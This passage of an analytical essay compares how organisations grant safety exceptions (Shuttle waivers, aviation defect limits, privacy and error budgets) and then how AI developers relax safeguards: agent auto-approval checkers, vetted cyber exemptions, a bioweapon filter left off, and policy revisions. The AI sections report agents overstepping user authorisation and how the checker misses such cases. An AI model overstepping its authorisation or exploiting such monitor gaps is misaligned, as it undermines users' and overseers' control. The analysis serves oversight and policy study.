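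The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared SUBSAFE with NASA and found that SUBSAFE granted very few waivers. Under SUBSAFE, a programme manager who wanted to adapt a requirement needed approval from both the body with final authority over technical requirements and the body that checked compliance. SUBSAFE was also relatively immune to budget pressure. At NASA, the Shuttle programme's manager had to weigh safety against cost and schedule, and the programme paid for much of the safety staff who oversaw it.

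SUBSAFE did this without a risk budget. The board notes that the submarine programme's quantitative safety assessments are deterministic rather than probabilistic. In a deterministic assessment, engineers check whether a pipe or valve can withstand a specified load with a specified margin. They don't calculate how often it will fail, so there are no risk figures to add up. The total risk stays small because reviewers refuse most requests for exceptions and few exceptions are in force at the same time.

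SUBSAFE is the strongest evidence that strict review can work without a numerical allowance. The accumulation argument assumed that nothing limits the number of exceptions, but under SUBSAFE the number is limited because independent reviewers are reluctant to approve them. That protection depends on the reviewers staying reluctant, whereas a written allowance would remain in place after a change of leadership, although a determined leader could raise it.

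NASA could not simply have copied this strictness. The board described SUBSAFE's requirements as "achievable", but many of NASA's were not. The Shuttle could hardly carry a spare set of landing gear, so a rule that every system must survive a failure was bound to produce a waiver for the struts. If reviewers had refused every such waiver, the Shuttle would never have flown. An organisation that wants few exceptions must first write rules its equipment can meet.

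Rewriting the rules can also hide risk. NASA left the Shuttle's main structure out of its failure analysis, and therefore off the critical items list, because it believed the structure had an adequate margin of strength. This avoided many waivers, but the 1988 committee doubted that anyone had proved the margin.

### What the cases cannot prove

None of these histories proves that waivers caused an accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board distinguished between the physical failures that destroyed the vehicle, underlying weaknesses that "can pave the way to catastrophic failure", and other observations that might have nothing to do with the accident. The handling of waivers belongs with the underlying weaknesses. The Shuttle completed 87 flights between the two accidents with thousands of waivers on record. Because an accident inquiry starts from a disaster, it provides little evidence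 of how often programmes with as many waivers have no accident.

A crowded schedule could also explain the Navy collisions. It leaves no time for certification, and it also tires crews and cuts into their practice. Collisions and expired certifications could therefore occur together even if renewing the certifications would not have prevented any collisions.

A good safety record is also hard to interpret. The board cites the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which had run reactors for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Even if such accidents happened once in 1,800 reactor-years on average, there would be about one chance in 20 of seeing none in that time. The board also reports that Air Force rockets, which go through an independent check before launch, failed 2.9 per cent of the time, against 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. It credits the check with a significant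 reduction in engineering errors, but military and commercial launches may also differ in their rockets and budgets.

The same difficulty affects the comparison between SUBSAFE and the Shuttle. The two programmes differed in the number of waivers, who granted them, who paid the reviewers and what the rules required. The board's comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences, so an organisation that copied only SUBSAFE's low number of waivers might not become safer.

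## When exceptions expire and when an allowance is renewed

Many Space Shuttle waivers lasted for the life of the programme. In civil aviation, permission to fly with a known defect normally expires after a stated time. For dangerous defects, engineers can calculate that time from the risk the defect adds. A risk allowance also has a time limit, called the window, after which it is renewed. If it is renewed often, even a small allowance can permit a very large total risk over the years.

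### How long an aircraft may fly with a dangerous defect

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect or repair, when an aircraft has an unsafe defect that other aircraft probably share. Every directive must include a deadline. EASA's guidance GM 21.A.3B(d)(4) explains how to judge whether the deadline is short enough, and the UK has guidance under the same number. EASA chose the figures in its guidance for large passenger aeroplanes.

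The calculation starts from a target of no more than one fatal accident caused by faults in the aircraft per 10 million flight hours. Over a typical life of 60,000 hours, an aircraft's risk of such an accident is therefore at most 6,000 in a million, or about one in 167. EASA assigns three quarters of that risk to the basic design and the remaining quarter, 1,500 in a million, to defects discovered in service. These defects are thus allowed to add a third to the design risk. EASA does not derive this fraction. It notes that an aircraft that spent a tenth of its life at ten times the normal risk would have about double the average risk, which might not be in the public interest, and judges that an increase of a third would probably be acceptable.

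EASA expects up to ten such defects in an aircraft's life and gives each a tenth of the allowance, or 150 in a million. The permitted time follows by division:

flight hours allowed = 150 in a million ÷ added risk per flight hour

A defect that adds a risk of 1 in a million per hour can therefore remain for 150 hours. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year reaches that limit in about 18 days, which EASA rounds to three weeks.

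| Added risk of a catastrophe (in a million per flight hour) | Flight hours by the formula | EASA's calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3,750 | 15 months |
| 0.1 | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 | 150 | 3 weeks |
| 10 | 15 | Return to base |

The formula alone would let an aircraft make a few extremely dangerous flights, because they would hardly change its lifetime risk. EASA therefore stops using it above a risk of 2 in a million per hour, which is 20 times the target and twice the risk from all other causes of fatal accidents combined. Above that level, EASA sees no alternative to grounding the aircraft, except perhaps specially authorised flights to bring it home empty.

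Before anyone calculates a deadline, EASA expects every available precaution, such as inspections, crew drills and route restrictions. Only the remaining risk enters the formula. Engineers must also assign that risk to the aircraft that may have the defect, without averaging it over aircraft known to be sound.

EASA also caps the chance of losing an aircraft across the whole affected fleet at 10 per cent. If 100 aircraft each use 150 in a million, that chance is 1.5 per cent, and it reaches the cap at about 670 aircraft. With 2,000 aircraft, each could use only 50 in a million, and the 150 hours in the example would shrink to 50. The deadline for a fleet is an average, however, so some aircraft can fly with the defect for longer if mechanics repair others sooner.

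The assumption of ten defects is the weak point, because EASA does not require anyone to track how much of its lifetime allowance each aircraft has used. EASA's steps for judging a deadline do not include counting an aircraft's earlier defects, so the eleventh would receive the same 150 in a million as the first. An aircraft with 20 defects, each repaired at the last permitted moment, would use 3,000 in a million, twice its allowance.

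The formula also assumes that the added risk stays constant, which is wrong for parts that wear out. AEC, the Spanish Association for Quality, has published slides with an alternative calculation for such parts. In its example, about 1 per cent of parts would fail in their first 100 flight hours, but 17 per cent of those that reached 200 hours would fail before 300. A single deadline based on the average failure rate would be too strict for new parts and too generous for worn ones. AEC also assumes an aircraft life of 30,000 hours, which halves each defect's share to 75 in a million.

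### Deferred defects and minimum equipment lists

Most defects are less serious. An airline keeps a minimum equipment list, based on a master list for the aircraft type, that shows which items may be out of order at takeoff and under what conditions. SKYbrary's *Acceptable Deferred Defect* (2022) defines its title term as a defect that meets the list's requirements and whose repair the airline has put off "within a specified limit". The list gives a standing permission, like Palo Verde's ten days for a generator.

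According to EASA's *FAQ n.142610*, an airline may not use the master list to postpone work that an airworthiness directive requires, unless the directive clearly allows it. Without this rule, an aircraft could reach the end of a calculated three-week limit and then gain more time from a list written without considering the defect.

Several deferred defects can also be dangerous together. One deferral might leave an aircraft without one of its engine-driven generators, and another might leave it without the generator on its auxiliary power unit. Each deferral may be acceptable while the other generator works. *EASA Regulatory Drivers for Reliability & Defect Control*, from the training company Sofema Online, summarises EASA's guidance that an airline deferring a repair should consider the cumulative effect of its deferred defects. Like the NRC's similar advice on licence changes, this guidance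 sets no maximum.

### Flying with faults in the engine controls

Regulators do set numerical limits on combinations of faults for one part of the aircraft, the electronic engine controls. Prescott and Andrews (2008), in *The Safe Dispatch of Aircraft with Known Faults*, explain how this came about. Electronic controls began to replace hydromechanical ones in the mid-1980s. The new controls were reliable and had built-in backups, but airlines applied the old rules on when an aircraft could leave, and delays and cancellations increased. Regulators responded with time-limited dispatch, which allows an aircraft to fly for a limited period with certain faults in its engine controls.

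The engine controls may cause a loss of thrust control no more than 10 times per million flight hours on average, the same limit as for the older systems. While a fault is present, the rate may rise to 100 per million hours. An aircraft may fly for the longer of two periods with a fault that puts the rate below 75, and for the shorter period with one that puts it between 75 and 100. It may not depart with a fault that puts the rate above 100.

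Prescott and Andrews model a simple system with two channels. One fault in it gives a rate of 0.025 per million hours and qualifies for the long period, while another gives 75 and qualifies for the short one. Together they give 125, so the aircraft may not leave. Two of the most trivial faults, with rates of 0.018 and 0.025, together give 50, more than 1,000 times their sum. The aircraft may still leave with both, but only because someone has calculated the rate for the pair.

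Two faults that could each wait for the long period may have to share a shorter deadline when they occur together. If mechanics then repair one, the other goes back to its original deadline rather than getting a new one. Risk-informed completion times at nuclear plants work similarly.

EASA also limits how much time a fleet may spend with faults. Its engine certification rules, *CS-E* (2025), require the manufacturer to show that the average rate still meets the target after weighting each permitted condition by the time spent in it. Suppose the controls lose thrust 5 times per million hours when healthy and 100 times with a particular fault. The average reaches 10 when engines spend just over 5 per cent of their time with that fault. The allowance is based on a forecast, which the manufacturer has to compare with what happens in service. Even if the average meets the target, an engine may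 not fly in a state where one more failure in its controls could have a hazardous effect.

The permitted times depend on experience as well as calculation. In EASA's example, the analysis supports 300 hours for the more serious faults and 2,700 for the others. EASA halves these to 150 and 1,350 to allow for uncertainty in the analysis. A new control system gets only 125 and 250 hours, because the analysis leaves out design mistakes, manufacturing faults and maintenance errors, which tend to appear only in use. The 150- and 1,350-hour limits are allowed once the system has a stable and acceptable record, which for large airliners may take 250,000 engine flight hours.

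This is a sound way to justify more time because a bad system would show up in the record. A system that loses thrust control 10 times per million hours would average 2.5 losses in 250,000 hours, and a system five times worse would average about 12. The same number of hours would reveal almost nothing about accidents that happen once in 10 million hours.

### Choosing the window

Expiry dates remove old exceptions, but the organisation still has to decide how often to renew the allowance. A department permitted 12 exceptions a year could have a yearly allowance of 12 or a monthly allowance of one. With the yearly allowance, it could make all 12 in January. Those exceptions might interact, and the department would then have to refuse every request until the next year, including the best ones. The monthly allowance prevents this, but a department that makes one exception a month stays within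 its limit and has made 120 after ten years. The total permitted is the allowance multiplied by the number of renewal periods, so a small allowance renewed often can permit many exceptions over a long period.

Calendar windows have a loophole. The department with the yearly allowance could make 12 exceptions on 31 December and another 12 the next day. A rolling window closes this loophole by always counting back over the same length of time. San Onofre's 1986 proposal did this by limiting outages in any 365 consecutive days.

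Renewing an allowance also causes problems when exceptions last longer than the period it covers. If an organisation may grant ten exceptions a quarter and each lasts a year, 40 can be in force at once without any quarter exceeding its limit. An exception should therefore count against the allowance for as long as it is in force.

An organisation can also combine a short-term limit on risk, to guard against bursts, with a long-term limit, to guard against slow accumulation. EASA's guidance sets both a ceiling on the risk of each flight and an allowance for the aircraft's whole life.

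### Apple's daily privacy allowance

Apple's collection of usage data shows the effect that renewing an allowance often can have. In 2016 the company announced that it would protect some of it with differential privacy, where ε measures the loss of privacy. Apple did not publish its settings, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, reconstructed them from the software. They read its configuration files, traced its code as it ran and watched its database over about six months. They found the following limits in version 10.12.3 for the four uses that Apple had announced first.

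| Data | Loss per item (ε) | Items added to the balance per day | Permitted loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Each item's loss was within the range that researchers normally use, but the daily total was not. The software also renewed the allowance every day, with no lifetime limit. The Mac did not yet collect links into apps, so its actual maximum was 6 a day, compared with 14 on an iPhone with iOS 10.1.1. At 6 a day, the worst-case total after a year is 2,190. A loss of 6 already lets one person's data change the probability of a result by a factor of about 400, and at 2,190 the mathematical guarantee gives no practical protection.

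Unused allowance also carried over, so someone who typed no emoji for 20 days would build up a balance of 20. If that person then typed two emoji in each of ten languages, the computer could send ten items that day and ten the next, although the allowance grew by only one a day. This carryover allowed the bursts that a daily limit should prevent.

Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale* suggests a defence. The company promises to protect single events, such as typing one emoji, and sends the data once a day without a device identifier. If nobody can tell that Monday's and Tuesday's reports came from the same person, the privacy losses may not add up against that person. Tang and colleagues thought this worth investigating but did not test it. The defence is reasonable as long as the reports cannot be linked, which ε does not measure.

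A limit on each use also does not cap the number of uses. For example, MacStories reports that Apple now applies differential privacy to data from users who share device analytics to improve Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features. If each new use gets its own daily allowance, the total allowance grows even though no existing limit changes.

Renewing an allowance is harder to justify for privacy loss than for equipment outages. If a generator returns to service without an accident, the danger from that outage is over. But leaked information stays leaked, so the start of a new day is no reason to stop counting earlier losses.

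### Error budgets at Google

Google renews its allowances too, but the harm it counts is mostly temporary. It sets a reliability target for each online service and treats the permitted shortfall as an error budget. The programming tutorial site Real Python gives an example in *error budget*. With a target of 99.9 per cent and a million requests, 1,000 may fail. If 420 have failed, the team has used 42 per cent of its budget.

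Reliability can also be measured as uptime, and a target of 99.99 per cent then permits 52.56 minutes of downtime a year. *Embracing Risk* explains that Google usually counts requests over a rolling window instead, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always working.

Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team that has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks stops all changes and releases except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent problems. New releases often cause failures, so the halt removes a likely source of them and lets the team work on reliability. The exemptions are sensible because blocking a security fix would add risk. Google says it does not intend the halt as a punishment.

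With a rolling window, one bad day can keep a service over its allowance for weeks. Suppose a service receives a million requests every four weeks and is allowed 1,000 failures in that time. If a faulty release causes 1,500 failures in one day, the service stays over its allowance until that day drops out of the window four weeks later, however well the team performs in the meantime.

Perhaps for this reason, Google does not always apply the rule strictly. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze on new features a drastic last resort and suggests that teams first agree to devote more time to reliability. In another post, Google Cloud describes a policy under which reliability engineers block releases when the 30-day budget is gone and nobody has found the root cause. A team that understands its failures might therefore keep releasing after its budget is gone. This is a reasonable compromise for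 a website, but it makes the limit depend on judgement again.

An error budget is also easier to measure than most risk budgets, because it counts failures that have already happened instead of estimating them with a model. This works because failed requests are frequent and usually do little harm. Reactor accidents are too rare and too harmful to manage by counting them.

### When an allowance becomes a right to spend

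Google wants its teams to use at least part of their budgets. One stated goal of its example policy is to give teams an incentive to balance reliability with other features. A team with 580 failures to spare can release a new feature sooner, and if something breaks, most users can try again.

The same attitude is dangerous where failures can kill people, as with the plant manager who uses up leftover outage hours in December just because they are available. EASA anticipates this problem by describing its calculated repair time as a theoretical maximum. It adds that nobody should use the method to avoid a faster repair that is possible without high expense or disruption. If a defect qualifies for 150 hours but the part is in stock and the aircraft is in the hangar overnight, the airline should repair it that night.

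How an allowance is renewed can affect how tempted managers are to use it up. If unused amounts expire on 31 December, managers have a reason to use them in December. If unused amounts carry over, as at Apple, managers can save them and make many exceptions in a short period. A rolling window gives managers less reason to do either, because old charges drop out one at a time, with no final day and no unused amounts to save. The organisation still has to ask whether each exception is worth making.

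The same objection applies to case-by-case review. Once reviewers have let one plant run for 62 days without a generator, the next owner will cite the decision as a precedent. Precedents can create a sense of entitlement as easily as an unspent balance can, and unlike a budget, they don't limit the total risk.

### Limits that rise whenever they bind

A fixed total is of little use if managers raise it whenever they reach it. A well-known example is the US debt limit, a legal cap on the federal government's borrowing. The US Treasury has counted 78 times since 1960 that Congress raised the cap, extended it temporarily or changed its definition. In July 2025 Congress raised it by $5 trillion. As a way to hold down the debt, the cap has failed.

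One problem with the cap on Treasury borrowing is that it takes effect too late. By the time the Treasury needs to borrow, Congress has already passed the spending and tax laws that make the borrowing necessary, and refusing an increase would mean leaving bills unpaid. A safety allowance has the same flaw if managers deduct a charge only after the work has begun. A plant that has already taken its generator apart can hardly return the hours to its allowance, so managers need to check the balance before work begins.

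Even so, every change to the debt limit required a public vote on a definite figure or date. Apple's limits changed much less visibly. Between versions 10.12.1 and 10.12.3 of its Mac software, the company doubled the number of new words that a computer could send each day. In a test version of iOS 11, Tang and colleagues found that the permitted daily privacy loss was at least 29 higher than in the earlier systems. They learned of both increases only by examining Apple's files, and warned that Apple could weaken its guarantees without anyone's knowledge or consent.

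An allowance can be worth having even if it is often raised, because someone has to approve each increase. That leaves a record of the decision, and critics can ask for the reasons. Under case-by-case review, the total risk can double without anyone choosing to double it. The benefit of an allowance depends on who approves the increases. If a department can raise its own allowance after using it up, the record will show only that the department granted its own requests. Frequent increases should also lead people to ask whether the original figure was realistic and whether the organisation is willing to keep to a limit.

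### When one failure cannot be undone

Renewing an allowance makes sense only if the organisation can survive a bad window, learn from it and do better in the next. Google, for example, can repair a service after a month of failures. If a single failure would destroy everything the allowance protects, recovery is impossible, so the risks from all the windows have to count towards one total.

A small annual allowance can add up to a large risk if it is renewed for long enough. An allowance of one chance in 1,000 per year, renewed every year, permits a 9.5 per cent chance of disaster over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. If an organisation keeps renewing any allowance above zero in full and uses it up each time, the chance of disaster approaches certainty. The total allowance stays bounded only if the renewals shrink fast enough, which amounts to spreading a single allowance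 over time.

An organisation has to judge the policy of renewing an allowance every year, and that policy eventually leads to disaster. Someone might object that an organisation that has survived the year faces the same choice as it did a year ago, so if one chance in 1,000 was acceptable then, it should be acceptable now. But the same argument will apply every year, just as it does at every setting of the self-torturer's dial, so it would justify renewing indefinitely.

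EASA's lifetime allowance shows that whether an allowance is renewed depends on its scope. An aircraft gets no second allowance halfway through its life, but its replacement gets a new one, so the allowance is renewed indefinitely across aviation as a whole. Societies accept this because a crash, although fatal for the people on board, does not end aviation or the society that depends on it. This reason does not apply to a failure that leaves no survivors anywhere, because nobody would be left to start again.

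An organisation that refuses to renew its allowance will eventually have to turn down exceptions that seem well worth making. It may still reduce the amount an earlier exception counted against the allowance if new evidence shows that the register overstated the risk. It may also approve changes that reduce risk, since these need no allowance. Otherwise, once the allowance is gone, it has to meet the requirement or stop the activity.

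## How exceptions to AI safeguards are decided now

AI developers mostly decide exceptions case by case, and none of the rules described below counts them against a fixed total. People grant exceptions at three levels. A user may let an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, take an action it could not take without approval. A developer may exempt a vetted customer or an internal team from a safeguard. A developer may also depart from its own safety policy, sometimes because a rival has weaker safeguards.

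| Decision | Who makes it | Baseline | What anyone adds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let an agent take an action | The user or an automatic check | What the user asked for | Refused actions in one session |
| Exempt a customer from a safeguard | The developer's reviewers | The standard safeguards | No total in the public guides |
| Depart from a safety policy | Executives, sometimes with the board | Practices described in the last report | An overall risk rating in words |
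| Relax safeguards after a rival's release | The developer | The rival's safeguards | The effect of that one change |

### Approving an agent's actions

The AI developer Anthropic built its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask the user before running a command or changing a file. Each approval made an exception for one action, and the rule still applied to the next. Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93 per cent of these prompts, and its post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Neither post gives the number of prompts or the period covered, so the difference does not show that users became less careful.

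Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when there is something substantial to read. An experiment gives better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

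The testers also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as the session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The histories of the Shuttle and the Navy only suggest that people review less carefully when requests pile up, whereas this experiment measured it. However, the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic approval the default.

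Its data from real use support the same conclusion. Of the sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with automatic approval. This evidence is weaker because another model graded the harm, the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, and users chose the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work.

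Many users had already stopped deciding case by case. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a standing permission for some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off. An earlier Anthropic study, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, covered all interactive use by people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. According to The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. It noted that some users may just have been adjusting a cautious default to their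 taste. People who found the agent unreliable may also have left before their 750th session, which would raise the automatic-approval rate without anyone changing their habits.

In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. As Anthropic describes the system, Claude Code automatically allows read-only actions and edits inside the user's project. A second model checks all other actions against more than twenty rules, on risks such as deleting data or sending it outside, and looks for signs that the user authorised them. It judges authorisation against the user's request, so a request to clean up old branches of a project does not clearly authorise deleting the copies that colleagues share. The second model also receives the session's earlier commands, so it can detect some dangerous combinations.

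Anthropic tested an early version of the checker on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and it missed 17 per cent of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example because the user had approved something similar before, a kind of precedent that can also mislead human reviewers.

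The system keeps one running total, a count of blocked actions. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user. This catches an agent that repeatedly attempts blocked actions, but a thousand approved actions of small risk leave the count at zero. A checker that catches 89 per cent of dangerous commands would let through at least one in a set of ten such commands about 69 per cent of the time, if its misses were independent.

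The checker is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a user's secrets to an outside address. This restriction resembles the list the National Research Council's committee wanted of Shuttle launch rules that nobody could waive, but it is less strict because the user can leave automatic mode or run the command by hand.

### Exempting vetted customers

Developers also relax safeguards for particular people, such as security staff, who need to know how an attack works in order to stop it. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which someone asks for a working attack on a published software flaw, to check that a repair holds. The standard model refuses, but with the exemption for approved defenders it writes the attack and a practice server to try it on. A second, more permissive model, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, will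 also build a tool for use against a live target. OpenAI said that approved defenders would still be refused help with stealing credentials or attacking other people's systems.

By November 2026 OpenAI ran these exemptions under the name Daybreak, with a lower tier called Blue and a higher one called Red. OpenAI reviews each application and considers the applicant's identity, the intended use, the risk and how much the applicant could strengthen security in general. After approval, an administrator still has to enable the exemption for particular staff or projects, and customers may not pass it on. Individuals cannot apply for Red, though OpenAI notes that some may have it "as an exception".

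The exemption also narrows as models become more capable. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but reducing them on GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red, and GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval. In effect, OpenAI treats the same relaxation as riskier on a stronger model, although it publishes no figure for the risk.

OpenAI monitors for misuse and requires individuals with the most permissive access to protect their accounts against phishing. Its public guide to Daybreak gives no expiry date for approvals, no procedure for withdrawing them and no count of those in force, though OpenAI may well have all three internally. The closest thing to a total is an April 2026 plan, reported in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Those figures were a growth target, with no indication of an upper limit.

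The number of exemptions matters on this scale even when every applicant is trustworthy. Suppose, with invented figures, that each exempted account has a one in 100,000 chance per year of causing a serious attack, because its owner turns malicious or a thief takes it over. One such account adds very little risk, but 5,000 of them would cause an attack about once every 20 years. If the accounts share a weakness, such as a flaw in the login system, one thief might take over many at once. Vetting lowers the risk from each account, but someone still has to decide how many accounts to exempt.

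Anthropic grants similar exemptions, including in biology. Its safeguards against weapons production include classifiers, models that block dangerous requests, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows exemptions for trusted users. In 2024, Anthropic described a plan to vet these users for trustworthiness and for the benefit of their work, and called the vetting a "compensating control" (Anthropic, 2026), much like the portable generators at Palo Verde. Anthropic also releases some models in two forms. According to its *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. None of these documents limits the number of exempt users.

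### An exemption that spread without a decision

A failure at Anthropic shows why a register matters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), citing the company's August 2026 Risk Report, describes how the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude from May 2025 to April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

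This was not strictly an exception for the contractors, since nobody had decided to exempt them. An exemption for a much smaller group had also covered the contractors, whom outside vendors had screened, often poorly. An expiry date on the flag would have forced someone to review it, and a list of everyone it covered might have revealed the error sooner.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another Claude model search every message people had sent. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result is reassuring, though it depends on the model having flagged the right transcripts.

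The gap also distorted Anthropic's overall risk assessment. The company did not consider these platforms as a source of risk in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, and has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed at that time from very low to low. It added that the discovery made other unknown problems of this kind more likely. An overall rating can include only the exceptions that assessors know about. Anthropic is also building controls to stop staff from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

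### Departing from a safety policy

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that describes its safeguards. It then either keeps to that description or tracks and reports "noteworthy changes and deviations". Each report covers the noteworthy deviations since the previous one and what they mean for overall risk.

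This reporting duty covers only the period since the previous report, like the one the NRC proposed for nuclear plants and then dropped. It also lets Anthropic decide which departures are noteworthy. Anthropic promises a "strong attempt" to prevent lasting changes from significantly increasing risk, but the promise does not cover temporary ones. A temporary departure can be just as dangerous while it lasts, as the nuclear rules on generator outages reflect.

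The reports do assess the risk that remains after all safeguards, without reference to earlier reports, and this could reveal a slow drift. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out how the August report divides the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that act in ways their makers would reject. It separates known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in some. For each part, the risk is the product of three quantities:

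risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

The three parts add up to a total, as in a probabilistic risk assessment, but Anthropic does not put numbers on them. It rated the total "low" in August, up from "very low" in February. Mowshowitz agrees that the parts can be added but doubts that anyone can measure them, and he knows of no strict definition that separates very low from low or medium. Without such a definition, nobody can say how much of a risk budget a new exception would use. The policy requires Anthropic to explain whether the benefits justify the risk, but a worse rating does not halt anything by itself.

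The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the board hears about these reports every quarter. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, can demand an outside review of a Risk Report, but had not done so by August 2026.

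OpenAI's public documents are organised around single models. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI writes one kind of report on whether a model has crossed a danger threshold and another on the design of its safeguards. The framework describes the safeguards OpenAI expects future models to need, and the company promises to show outsiders that they are sufficient. OpenAI judges sufficiency for each model, and the framework leaves open how that judgement would account for exemptions given to thousands of customers.

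### Changing the policy instead

A developer that finds a rule inconvenient can also rewrite it. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four ways it had fallen short. One set of tests had finished three days after a three-month deadline, and the tests in one area had not been designed to establish a required safety buffer. Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk. It then extended the deadline to six months and replaced the fixed buffer with a more general requirement. Both changes had sensible reasons, since rushed tests can be poor and nobody could yet calculate a reliable buffer, but the same conduct would no longer count as a departure from the policy.

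By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy, five of them that year. As with Shuttle waivers, the count is a poor measure of risk, because some revisions made the policy stricter. A revision that April, for example, gave the Trust its power to demand outside reviews. But the February revision removed a central commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that people had relied on such promises when making important decisions.

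In May 2026 Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and the new one covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. The August report concluded that Anthropic's models might give relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz would like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count, because people are good at finding reasons to proceed when a release is near. He would still let companies change their rules, since a company that can never relax a rule will avoid making strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changes made in response to a pending event.

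The board approves every revision, and Anthropic publishes the new text with a list of changes by the day it takes effect. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, similarly requires the largest developers to publish any material change to their safety framework within 30 days, with a justification. It does not require a regulator to approve the change, or the developer to report the combined effect of all changes since the first version.

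Developers also keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to address Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its own practice. Anthropic (2026) likewise lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A developer could therefore depart from its voluntary policy while still following its compliance document.

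### Comparing with rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows another kind of departure. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

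The objection is that the industry's baseline risk can then rise without anyone choosing to raise it. Suppose a careless developer releases a system with a risk of 10, in invented units, while five careful developers have systems with a risk of 2 each. If the risks are separate, the total is 20. Each careful developer could relax to 9 and still be more protective than the careless one. If all five did so, the total would rise to 55. The first to relax would raise the total by 35 per cent, which OpenAI's third condition ought to rule out. The fifth would raise it by only 15 per cent, because the total would already be 48. If developers measure their own increase against the industry's current total, the same increase looks smaller the later they make it.

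OpenAI's fourth condition does limit how far this process can lower safeguards. A developer that must stay more protective than the least protective developer cannot push the industry below that developer's level. A looser rule that let each release be slightly riskier than the riskiest system on the market could push it lower.

The argument for such clauses is that the risks often overlap. If criminals can already get help from the careless developer's system, a refusal by the others protects hardly anyone and denies some help to honest users. In the extreme case, the total is 10 whatever the careful developers do. Anthropic argues more broadly that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen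 but looked likely enough to prepare for. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

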